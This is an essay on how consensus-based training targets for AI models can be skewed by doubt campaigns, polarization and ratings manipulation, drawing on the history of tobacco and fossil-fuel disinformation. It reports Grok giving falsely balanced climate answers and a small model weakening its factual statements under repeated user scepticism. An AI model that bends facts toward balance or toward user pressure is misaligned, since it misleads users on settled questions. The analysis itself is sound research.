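# Manufactured Doubt, Strategic Polarization and AI Trained on Agreement

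## Using agreement to decide which answers are correct

Developers train AI language models partly by rewarding good answers, so someone has to decide which answers are good. A computer can check a sum or a piece of code, but it usually can't check answers to questions that divide the public. Several proposals rely on agreement among people instead: an answer counts as correct if experts agree on it, if it lies between two political camps, or if members of both camps approve of it. But people can manipulate agreement. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies worked for decades to make well-supported findings look unsettled, and a party's leaders can split the public over a factual question even when the evidence hasn't changed. Such efforts may also distort what an AI system learns from agreement.

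The evidence leaves little doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put average warming over 2016–2025 at 1.26 °C above the 1850–1900 level and attributed 1.24 °C of it to human activity, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. But the American public is split along ideological lines on whether humans are the main cause. A developer could train a model to answer "yes, nearly all of it", to say that scientists think so and others disagree, or to avoid the subject, and someone at the company chooses which.

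Companies have made different choices. In 2025 a climate scientist and a reporter each asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, Grok's answers presented the findings of US science agencies alongside the claims of people who play down the risk, and one included a complaint about "extreme rhetoric on both sides". ChatGPT and Google's Gemini gave a plain yes. Grok's output attributed the difference to an effort by xAI to make it "politically neutral", but a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, and xAI did not comment. By November the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather found that Grok gave accurate answers on climate and vaccines with surprising consistency, so either the balancing was shallow or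 xAI had changed it.

### How a model learns from ratings

The best-known method for teaching a model which answers to prefer is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual process. The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and trains it on example answers until it can respond to questions. The model then writes two or more answers to the same question. A rater, a person whose judgement becomes training data, marks which one is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The developer uses a large collection of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer and give each one a single numerical score. Finally, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores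 them, and training makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

Suppose one answer to the warming question reads "Yes, human activity caused nearly all of it" and the other reads "Human and natural factors both play a part, and views differ". If most raters prefer the vaguer answer, the reward model will score vague answers highly and the final model will write more of them. No step in this process requires anyone to check the temperature record. Lambert notes more generally that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

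RLHF also leaves open what should happen when raters disagree. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat this as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences, and argue that the standard method largely sidesteps it. Developers pool all the raters' comparisons and train on the pool. The model's answers then depend on whom the developers hired as raters, and in what proportions, whether or not anyone thought of the hiring as a decision about truth.

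In some subjects, a program can check whether an answer is correct and supply the reward directly, so training doesn't have to rely on agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games, and factual questions that a database can answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call the lack of such checks in other subjects a verification gap in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Many developers now fill this gap with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. Rubrics move the difficulty to the people who write them, who still have to specify the right answer about warming.

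A developer could store the figure for human-induced warming, 1.24 out of 1.26 °C, in a database and mark answers to the warming question against it. Thermometers can't show how much of the warming is human-induced, so the figure comes from an attribution analysis by more than 70 scientists, who followed methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Trusting those scientists seems entirely reasonable, but a sceptical user will notice that the developer has decided to go by expert agreement.

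### Four targets

A training process's truth target is the standard it uses to decide whether an answer is correct. A consensus-based target defines correctness by agreement among people, without checking the answer directly. Four versions matter here, and an invented example helps distinguish them. In it, 100 people estimate what share of recent warming is due to human activity. The 60 people in one political camp all answer 90 percent, and the 40 in the other all answer 20 percent.

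An expert-consensus target uses the answer specialists agree on, regardless of what these 100 people believe. Here, agreement among specialists is close to 100 percent. The argument for this target is that specialists have examined the evidence and most people have not. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) relies on it, testing AI models on climate change because the documented scientific consensus provides an unusually clear right answer. Ordinary training already pushes models in roughly this direction. According to *Consensus machines* (Hausfather, 2025), text prediction favours common and consistent answers, and preference training then narrows the range further. Hausfather adds that the result "isn't a vote of experts" but reflects whatever the data and the later training make likely.

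This approach works only if experts agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes mental-health experts who disagreed when rating chatbot responses. On one factor, boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087. This statistic is near 1 when raters agree and near 0 when a score depends mostly on who gave it. The experts disagreed most over suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want guidance. Averaging their scores produced labels that matched none of the experts' judgements.

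A midpoint target treats the answer halfway between the two camps as correct. For the imaginary population that is 55 percent, regardless of how many people are in each camp. This target is attractive because it is even-handed. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give a moral argument for neutrality, that it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and an epistemic one, that it is often hard to know which view is best. No published method appears to reward the exact midpoint, but the one in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) is close. A language model writes a left-slanted and a right-slanted text on each topic, and a judge scores answers using the two texts as reference points. A small change to this method would reward the answer midway between them.

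With a median target, the developer sorts everyone by their answer and uses the answer of the person in the middle. In the example that person belongs to the larger camp, so the target is 90 percent. The best argument for a median is that people gain nothing by exaggerating. If all forty members of the smaller camp claim zero instead of 20, the midpoint drops from 55 to 45 and the median does not move. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a related result for AI training. If each person's preferences take a simple linear form, and the rule counts only which way each person votes on each question, not how strongly, then nobody gains by misreporting. Economists call such a rule strategyproof.

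Under two-sided approval, people judge texts rather than positions, and an answer passes only if enough people in each camp approve of it. The working model is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write short corrections to posts and other users rate them. X shows a note only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, as measured by a bridging score. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a prediction of that score as a training reward for AI.

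Their case rests on legitimacy. They argue that professional fact-checking is slow and that much of the public distrusts it, whereas people can accept a verdict their own side helped to reach. In their view, who drafted the note matters little as long as a varied group of people decided to show it. This is a serious argument, because a correct answer may do little good if half the audience distrusts its source, and a company that appoints itself the judge of disputed questions gives that half a reason to distrust it. But people can approve a note without coming to believe the correct answer. Both camps might approve a note that gives the temperature rise and omits the cause. Li and colleagues themselves warn that polished but misleading notes could pass if helpfulness ratings track accuracy imperfectly.

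Developers also have commercial reasons to care about approval across parties. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, described a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discuss contentious topics. More users trusted the answers when the researchers prompted the models to be neutral. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) likewise ties ChatGPT's usefulness to whether people trust it to be objective. These commercial reasons make approval from both sides a convenient thing to measure, though they don't commit a company to seeking that approval or a midpoint.

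### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether human activity caused the warming is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. How heavily a country should tax carbon is largely a question of value. Two people can accept every figure in Forster and colleagues' paper and still disagree about the tax, because one cares more about this year's heating bills and the other about people not yet born.

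A midpoint can be a sensible aim for the tax. If one camp wants no tax and the other wants $100 a tonne, $50 is a recognisable compromise in which each side gives something up. But the 55 percent in the earlier example is just a wrong number that both camps dislike equally. This mistake is called false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence for them is very unequal.

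Cheon builds the distinction into the experiment. Models are expected to state the consensus clearly on factual items and to correct common myths, while value-laden items form a separate set excluded from the main results. The three small open models in the study did not resort to false balance when a user expressed doubt in a single message. Over five turns of increasing scepticism, however, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, became markedly less firm about the facts, although it became firmer in rebutting myths.

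A midpoint is not fully neutral even on questions of values. Fisher and colleagues note that the moderate position is itself political, and that taking no stance tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. A more modest approach is to describe the main views and let the reader choose, and existing training already produces something similar. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares one model before and after alignment training, the stage meant to make its behaviour acceptable to users. Given the start of a sentence about abortion access, the earlier version continued "a right, not a privilege", while the later one gave a neutral summary of arguments. Such a summary is defensible for abortion but would be false balance on the cause of global warming, so a developer has to separate questions of value from questions of fact before choosing the training target.

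Disputes about facts are not always easy to separate from disputes about values. The question to Grok was whether climate change is an "urgent threat", and "urgent" combines a forecast of harms with a judgement about how much those harms matter. Anyone who wants a factual dispute to get the gentler treatment that a clash of values deserves has an incentive to phrase it in terms that mix the two.

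### Where a manipulator can act

Someone who wants to distort a consensus-based target can manipulate the evidence people see, the group loyalties that shape how they interpret it, or the ratings they submit.

Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to make a well-supported finding look unsettled, as the tobacco companies did with the harms of smoking. It influences raters through the evidence they see, so nobody has to tell them what to answer. A rater who has mostly seen material suggesting that the science is unsettled will conclude that it is, and will mark down an answer that sounds too sure.

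Strategic polarization ties a factual question to party identity, so that partisans divide over it. The available evidence can stay the same, but people now associate one answer with the other side. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred AI models that reinforced their own views. This preference directly affects how people rate answers.

The crudest method is to tamper with the ratings themselves. Raters can misreport what they think, or a group can coordinate its votes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a rater can gain by misreporting under two existing methods for combining raters' preferences, so raters can have an incentive to misreport even without an organised campaign.

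Ratings fraud needs dishonest raters, but people influenced by doubt campaigns or party loyalty report what they believe. A strategyproof rule removes the reason to lie but does not correct honest mistakes. Screening out unreliable raters does not obviously help either. It can have large effects. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. But the signs of a genuine preference they list include stability over time, consistency across different wordings and a fit with the person's other attitudes, and someone who has sincerely doubted climate science for twenty years would show all three.

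Developers cannot always tell a deliberately false rating from a sincere one. In June 2025 Musk asked users of X for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found numerous falsehoods among the replies, including the claim that exposure to second-hand smoke is not real. The same reply could have come from someone who was joking, someone trying to spoil the data, or someone who believed it after the tobacco industry's decades of efforts to cast doubt on the subject.

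## How tobacco and fossil-fuel companies made settled science look contested

The tobacco industry began disputing health research more than seventy years before someone told Musk that second-hand smoke is not real, starting with the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. In December 1952 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that heavy smoking was much more common among 1,465 lung-cancer patients than among an equal number of patients with other diseases. The same month *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". A year later Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that 44 percent of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar developed cancer.

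On 14 December 1953 Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, brought together the heads of the largest US cigarette makers at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They met the public-relations firm Hill & Knowlton to plan a response, which led to the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran the committee for the industry, from offices one floor below its own in the Empire State Building. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, by the historian Allan Brandt (2012), describes planning papers in which the firm wanted the word "research" in the name to make the committee's statements more credible.

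The committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to court papers quoted in *TIRC Announced*. The companies promised to support research on smoking and health. They also gave reasons for not worrying yet, including that there was "no agreement among the authorities regarding what the cause is". A reader who believed this claim about experts could conclude that the question was open without considering the evidence from mice or hospital patients.

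That spring the committee sent out a booklet called *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*. Doctors, policy-makers and journalists were among the nearly 200,000 people who received it. The booklet consisted largely of quotations from 36 scientists who questioned the link between smoking and cancer. Even if all 36 were sincere, a doctor reading it could not tell whether they were 36 out of 40 or 36 out of several thousand.

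The committee hired Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society, to give it scientific authority. *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (Little, 1960), a speech to a county cancer association, puts the committee's research grants to independent scientists at about $3.5 million over six years. Some of this money paid for respectable work, but good studies of other causes of cancer still helped the companies by making smoking seem less likely to be the cause. Formal models of the tobacco strategy show how true findings can mislead even careful readers.

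Tobacco industry lawyers helped choose which outside research to fund. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an analysis of leaked company papers, found that scientific merit played little role in which projects were selected, despite the industry's public assurances about its review process.

### What tobacco companies knew

In private, company staff reached conclusions much closer to the cancer researchers'. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies for the company in 1953 and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer. This was an informal survey of experts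 they had chosen to visit, but it found almost no disagreement four years after the companies had told 43 million people that the authorities did not agree.

The companies' statements about addiction followed the same pattern. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive. The memo assessed the damage that a forthcoming report by the US Surgeon General might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the document as evidence that top executives knew the dangers of smoking by the early 1960s. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

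The best-known document in the record is "Smoking and Health Proposal", a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo containing the sentence "Doubt is our product". Accounts of its origin differ, and many attribute it only to "the tobacco industry". The UCSF Industry Documents Library, an archive of 14 million tobacco-company documents, keeps it among Brown & Williamson's records. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* also credits the company, but offers only an educated guess about who wrote the memo.

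The writer proposed answering the industry's critics by putting editorial text into cigarette advertisements. The writer argued that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a means of "establishing a controversy". Once the public thought there was a controversy, the company would be able to present what the writer called the real facts about smoking and health.

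The memo is one company's marketing pitch, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' shared lobbying body, is better evidence. Panzer looked back on the approach as a long-standing strategy. In the extracts in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, Panzer praised it as "brilliantly conceived" and summarised it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

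### The racketeering judgment of 2006

In 1999 the US government sued the main cigarette companies under a federal law against racketeering. After a trial of about nine months with 84 witnesses, District Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found that from at least 1953 until at least 2000 they had repeatedly and falsely denied that smoking harms health. She also found that they had deceived the public about addiction, the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes, marketing to young people and second-hand smoke.

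Kessler found "overwhelming evidence" of racketeering, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She ordered the companies to stop using terms such as "low tar" and "light", and to publish corrective statements in newspapers, on television and on cigarette packs. An appeals court had earlier prevented her from imposing the most expensive remedies. It upheld most of her decision in 2009, and the companies began running the corrective advertisements in 2017, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

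Because this was a civil case, the government had to show only that its account was more likely true than not. But the judgment still carries more weight than a history book would, because the companies' lawyers could dispute each document and cross-examine each witness. Kessler had to decide whether the companies had schemed to defraud smokers, but not how many people had believed them.

### The fossil-fuel campaign

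Exxon started from a different position than the tobacco companies because its own scientists had researched carbon dioxide since the late 1970s. In August 1981 one of them, Roger Cohen, objected when a colleague wrote in a draft that the effects of warming by 2030 would probably be well short of catastrophic. Cohen thought it "distinctly possible" that the effects would later become catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the world's population.

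In June 1988 James Hansen of NASA testified to the US Senate that global warming had begun. Less than two months later Joseph Carlson, an Exxon spokesperson, wrote in a memo that the company's public position was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Brulle, Franta and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a deliberate effort to direct attention to uncertainty while the evidence was mounting. The brief supports one side of a lawsuit, and a charitable reader could take the memo alone as ordinary caution, because Carlson also recommended a balanced scientific approach and wanted the company to resist overstatement.

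The industry's actions over the next decade make the memo look less innocent. In 1989 oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding limits on emissions. In handouts, it told legislators and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was poorly understood.

The coalition's own scientific advisers disagreed, writing in a 1995 draft that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for a possible human impact on climate, was "well established and cannot be denied". They also found the theories of prominent contrarians unconvincing. Andrew Revkin (2009), in *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate*, reported that the coalition's operating committee asked the advisers to drop that part. BP, Shell and Ford had left the coalition by 2000, and it closed in 2002.

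The American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association for US oil and gas companies, produced the most explicit plan. In December 1997 governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission cuts. Four months later a team that the institute had assembled, including Exxon, drafted a communications strategy. The team wrote that victory would come when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and this recognition became part of the "conventional wisdom". They proposed to recruit and train five scientists with no long history in the public debate and send them to talk to the media.

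The draft leaked within weeks, and it is unclear how much of it anyone carried out. It is still good evidence of what the team wanted, and none of the victories it listed required changing climate scientists' minds.

By 2002 the same advice was circulating in the Republican Party. The pollster Frank Luntz warned in a memo that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to think the science was settled, so he told Republicans to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He conceded in the same memo that the scientific debate was closing against them, and in 2019 he told a Senate committee that he had been wrong. Such advice may have contributed to the party divide on climate, which also has other causes.

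### Measuring the gap in Exxon's documents

A few quotations can't show what a company's documents say as a whole, because a critic can always find a damning memo in a large enough archive. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes tried to address this problem in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017). They collected 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces) from *The New York Times*. They coded each document by whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused, making allowance for doubts that were reasonable when the document appeared.

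| Type of document | Acknowledged human-caused climate change, among those taking a position |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Advertorials | 12% |

Another 81 percent of the advertorials expressed doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

ExxonMobil rejected the study. Vijay Swarup, a company vice-president, published a formal comment on it in 2020, and a content-analysis specialist hired by the company had judged the study's method unreliable and biased. The company also complained that Supran and Oreskes had treated Exxon and Mobil as one firm. This complaint had some force, because the two merged only in 1999. Before then, Mobil had bought the advertorials while most of the internal documents came from Exxon, and a conflict between an Exxon document and a Mobil advertorial doesn't show that either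 company contradicted itself.

Supran and Oreskes responded in 2020 with additional documents showing that Mobil did mainstream climate research while running advertisements that challenged the science, and that Exxon expressed doubt in public under its own name. This seems to answer the objection about the merger. Critics of the company still did the coding, and scientific papers and advertisements have different purposes, but that difference doesn't explain why the advertisements so often contradicted the papers on a question of fact.

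In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes then compared the private projections that the company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the test, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. On average, the scientists had expected warming of 0.20 °C per decade, give or take 0.04. The study also used a skill score, on which a perfect forecast gets 100 percent and a forecast no better than assuming no warming gets zero. The company's projections averaged 72 percent, while the forecasts that Hansen presented to the Senate in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

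Exxon's scientists and academic scientists were getting similar answers, and the company could see this at the time. That agreement matters more than the accuracy of Exxon's projections, because its scientists had copied some of them from outside researchers and nobody in 1982 could know which forecasts would turn out well.

ExxonMobil responded that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors after a full trial and praised the diligence of its staff. That case was about how the company accounted for the future cost of climate regulation, so it did not settle whether the company had misled the public about the science.

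### The record in court up to 2026

No court has issued a judgment against the oil companies comparable to the 2006 tobacco judgment, though state and local governments have been seeking one. Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, alleging that they had played down the risks of climate change despite their own research. The companies replied that federal law governs pollution that crosses state borders and bars the suit.

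The US Supreme Court heard their argument on 5 October 2026. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with earlier litigation over tobacco and opioids. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, answered that those suits were more specific about the harm and did not involve air or water pollution. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described a majority that seemed sceptical of Boulder, while ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) described a court searching for consensus. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, and a 4–4 tie would let the case go ahead in Colorado.

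The court will probably rule by the end of June 2027 on whether state courts may hear such claims. It will not decide whether the companies deceived anyone, but a broad ruling in their favor could prevent a trial on that question. More than two dozen similar suits are pending, according to *Climate Deception Suit Comes To The Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026), and most of them might not survive such a ruling.

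Meanwhile, lower courts have let some of these cases continue. On 2 November 2026, an Oregon judge allowed a suit for more than $51 billion to proceed against Exxon, the American Petroleum Institute and others. The plaintiff, Multnomah County (2026), announced that the judge had denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if they were true.

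Litigation also makes documents public. Massachusetts sued Exxon in 2019 for deceiving consumers and investors, and the docket in Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp* shows that the two sides were still disputing evidence in April 2026. Kusnetz (2026) reported in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* that the state's filings include documents that had not been public.

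Regunberg (2026), in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*, quotes a 1992 paper on Exxon's operations in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada, which concluded that offshore work would become "easier and less costly" if the ice thinned as predicted. Regunberg, who advocates for the lawsuits, takes this as proof that Exxon privately had a sophisticated understanding of climate change. The paper does show that people at Exxon used climate forecasts for planning while the company stressed uncertainty in public. But careful engineers plan for things that might not happen, so it does not show that senior managers regarded the forecasts as certain.

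### Five techniques and what each one attacks

People usually can't check for themselves whether experts agree, so they infer it from what researchers have published, how many experts seem to be on each side, whether those experts seem independent of one another, and how the news presents them. They also have some idea of how much proof is enough. The tobacco and fossil-fuel campaigns tried to influence all of these.

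| Technique | Example | Part of the apparent consensus it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Funded research | Tobacco grants for work on other possible causes of cancer | The published evidence, which comes to contain more rival explanations |
| Outside experts | The 36 scientists in the 1954 booklet; the five that the oil industry's team wanted to train | The apparent number of experts on each side |
| Front groups | The Global Climate Coalition | The apparent independence of the doubters, since one interest can speak under several names |
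| Demands for certainty | Exxon's 1988 position; Luntz's advice | The amount of proof people expect before they call a question settled |
| Pressure for equal airtime | The oil industry's 1998 goal of "balance" in media coverage | The proportions in which the public encounters the two sides |

The tobacco committee is a less clear-cut front group than the climate coalition, because the words "Tobacco Industry" in its name showed readers who was paying. But they did not know that a public-relations firm was running the committee, or that lawyers were helping to pick the industry's research.

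Demands for certainty are hard to answer because science rarely delivers proof beyond all doubt. In 1988, for example, climate scientists were unsure how fast the planet would warm. A company can therefore emphasise uncertainty without making a false statement. It misleads by treating uncertainty about the amount of warming as if it were uncertainty about whether humans cause any.

The industry's plan to get equal airtime was well suited to journalists, who have professional reasons to report both sides. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined a sample of 636 articles about global warming from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In 53 percent of them, the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. The study can't show how much of this false balance came from industry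 pressure and how much from journalistic habit.

The scientific literature looked different. For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Oreskes (2004) read the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003. Three-quarters accepted the consensus view explicitly or implicitly, the rest took no position, and none rejected it. A developer building an expert-consensus target in 2003 would therefore have got the right answer from research papers, but would have concluded from good newspapers that scientists were split. A determined sponsor can still find a few dissenters. The US Energy Department, for example, chose five critics of mainstream climate science to write its 2025 climate report.

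The choice of experts matters too. In a 1960 poll by the American Cancer Society, only about a third of US doctors agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer. Most people would consider doctors experts, but a target based on their views would have been wrong, even though the researchers who studied the question had mostly made up their minds. The 1954 booklet, whose main audience was doctors, may be part of the explanation, but 43 percent of the doctors in the poll smoked, so they had their own reason to hope the researchers were mistaken.

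### How much the campaigns delayed belief and policy

The documents are much better evidence of what the companies intended than of what they achieved. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who named smoking as a cause of lung cancer rose from about four in ten in 1954 to about seven in ten in 1969, while the industry was working hardest to hold it down. It might have risen faster without the campaign, but the polls can't show by how much. Cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963 and began its long decline after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which suggests that an authoritative statement of the consensus could still influence the public.

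In his 1972 memo, Panzer, an insider, credited the strategy with helping the industry to "win important battles" in the courts and in politics, but thought its position with the public "has deteriorated and will continue to worsen". He was pitching a new project, so he had a reason to exaggerate the failure. Still, doubt was plausibly better at delaying laws and lawsuits than at changing minds. Doubt gives legislators who want to do nothing the respectable excuse they need, and it may be enough to make a jury hesitate.

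The most direct evidence of influence on climate policy comes from 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Briefing notes for a State Department official who was about to meet the Global Climate Coalition credited the decision partly to the coalition's input. But that credit may have been meant to flatter the coalition, and the treaty was already in trouble. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. Senators could hold both objections and still accept the science. Oil companies would also have lobbied against carbon limits even if no voter had doubted the cause of warming.

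Researchers can't compare the United States with an identical country where the campaigns never happened. A simple comparison over time could mislead, because companies spend more on spreading doubt when the evidence against them is getting stronger, which is also when the public is most likely to be starting to accept it. A successful campaign could then look useless, or even counterproductive.

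In lawsuits over tobacco and climate change, smokers and local governments benefit if the public was deceived, while companies benefit if everyone knew the risks all along. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor described how cigarette makers argued in their defence that everyone had always known smoking was bad for them, so a smoker who started in 1962 had only himself to blame. Exxon has tried something similar in Massachusetts, asking the state for documents that it contended would show that consumers and investors were generally aware of climate risks. In July 2024 a judge limited the request to material that was already public.

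## Why a selection of true findings can mislead careful readers

When someone else chooses which findings a reader sees, the reader can become nearly certain of something false, even if every finding is genuine and the reader weighs each one correctly. A doctor who read the tobacco industry's 1954 booklet might have come away with false beliefs without the industry lying or the doctor reading carelessly.

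Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner demonstrated this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) with a computer simulation of the tobacco strategy. Researchers can add or remove the propagandist in a simulation and leave everything else the same, which they can't do with the historical record.

### How the simulation works

Scientists compare two options, A and B, which could be an old and a new treatment. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either a little better than A or worse by the same margin. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A and learn nothing from it. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they talk to, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule,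 the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. A run ends when every scientist is more than 99 percent sure that B is better, or when all of them have stopped trying it.

Policy-makers only receive evidence, and each one hears from some of the scientists. They start out sceptical, with a belief in B between 0 and 0.5. The propagandist sees all the scientists' results and wants policy-makers to prefer A. Under selective sharing, the propagandist passes on only genuine results in which B happened to do badly. The policy-makers treat these as ordinary evidence.

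Weatherall and colleagues simulated groups of 4 to 50 scientists, with studies of 1 to 1,000 trials and success rates for B from 51 to 70 percent. A policy-maker could hear from any number of the scientists, from one to all of them. Weatherall and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 runs, leaving out those in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer (at most about a tenth).

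### A worked example

Suppose B's true success rate is 55 percent and each study has ten trials. By chance, about 26 percent of these studies will show fewer than five successes and make B look worse than A. Another 23 percent will show exactly five, and the remaining half will favour B.

A reader who knows that B's success rate is either 55 or 45 percent should multiply the odds that B is better by 55/45, or 11/9, for each success, and divide them by 11/9 for each failure:

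new odds = old odds × (11/9)^(successes − failures)

Suppose 20 such studies have typical results, with 110 successes and 90 failures in all. Five of the studies are contrary, three with four successes each and two with three each. The reader begins 25 percent confident that B is better, the policy-makers' average starting point in the simulation.

| What the reader sees | Successes | Failures | Final confidence that B is better |
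|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 110 | 90 | 95% |
| The five contrary studies alone | 18 | 32 | 2% |
| Ten typical studies, plus the five contrary ones from a propagandist | 73 | 77 | 13% |
| All 20 studies, then the five contrary ones again | 128 | 122 | 53% |

The reader who ends up at 2 percent calculated correctly from real data. Even the reader who also heard from half the scientists ends up more doubtful than before.

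Large studies leave a propagandist much less to use. Only about 13 percent of hundred-trial studies will be contrary, with fewer than fifty successes. If scientists ran 200 trials as two large studies, the chance that neither was contrary would be 75 percent, compared with about 0.2 percent if they ran the same trials as 20 small studies. A contrary large study is more persuasive than a contrary small one, but not by enough to make up for being rarer. For every hundred trials, the propagandist gets an average surplus of about eight failures over successes to publicise from small studies, and less than one from large studies.

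### When policy-makers end up wrong

The full simulation repeats this contest round after round. Weatherall and colleagues describe it as a tug of war, which they summarise in an equation:

new belief = Y_P × Y_S × old belief

Y_S, the average effect of the scientists' reports on the policy-maker's belief in B, is always above 1, and Y_P, the propagandist's average effect, is always below 1. If their product is below 1, the policy-maker's belief in B falls even as the evidence for B accumulates.

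In many settings the policy-makers reached "near certainty in the false belief" while the scientists converged on the truth. Without the propagandist, policy-makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. Policy-makers were harder to mislead when they heard from more of the scientists, when B was clearly better than A, or when the studies were large.

Hiring more scientists often helped the propagandist. If each policy-maker still heard from the same number of scientists, the additional ones mainly produced more contrary results for the propagandist to share. A long scientific debate could also do harm, because when the propagandist is winning, every additional round pushes the policy-makers further from the truth. Earlier simulations, by contrast, had found that scientists who take longer to agree are often more likely to be right, because they don't settle too soon on a bad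 theory.

Under biased production, the propagandist runs new trials of B, using the same honest methods as the scientists, and publishes only the studies that favour A. The best tactic is to make each study as small as possible. A propagandist who can run a thousand trials could treat each one as a separate study and publish only the failures, about 450 of them, making B appear never to work. A single study of a thousand trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. Extra scientists do help policy-makers in this case, because the propagandist is no longer using their results.

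Biased production costs money, and readers may dismiss a study once they learn who paid for it. Weatherall and colleagues therefore think selective sharing is often the better strategy for a company, especially when many scientists are using small studies to work on a hard problem.

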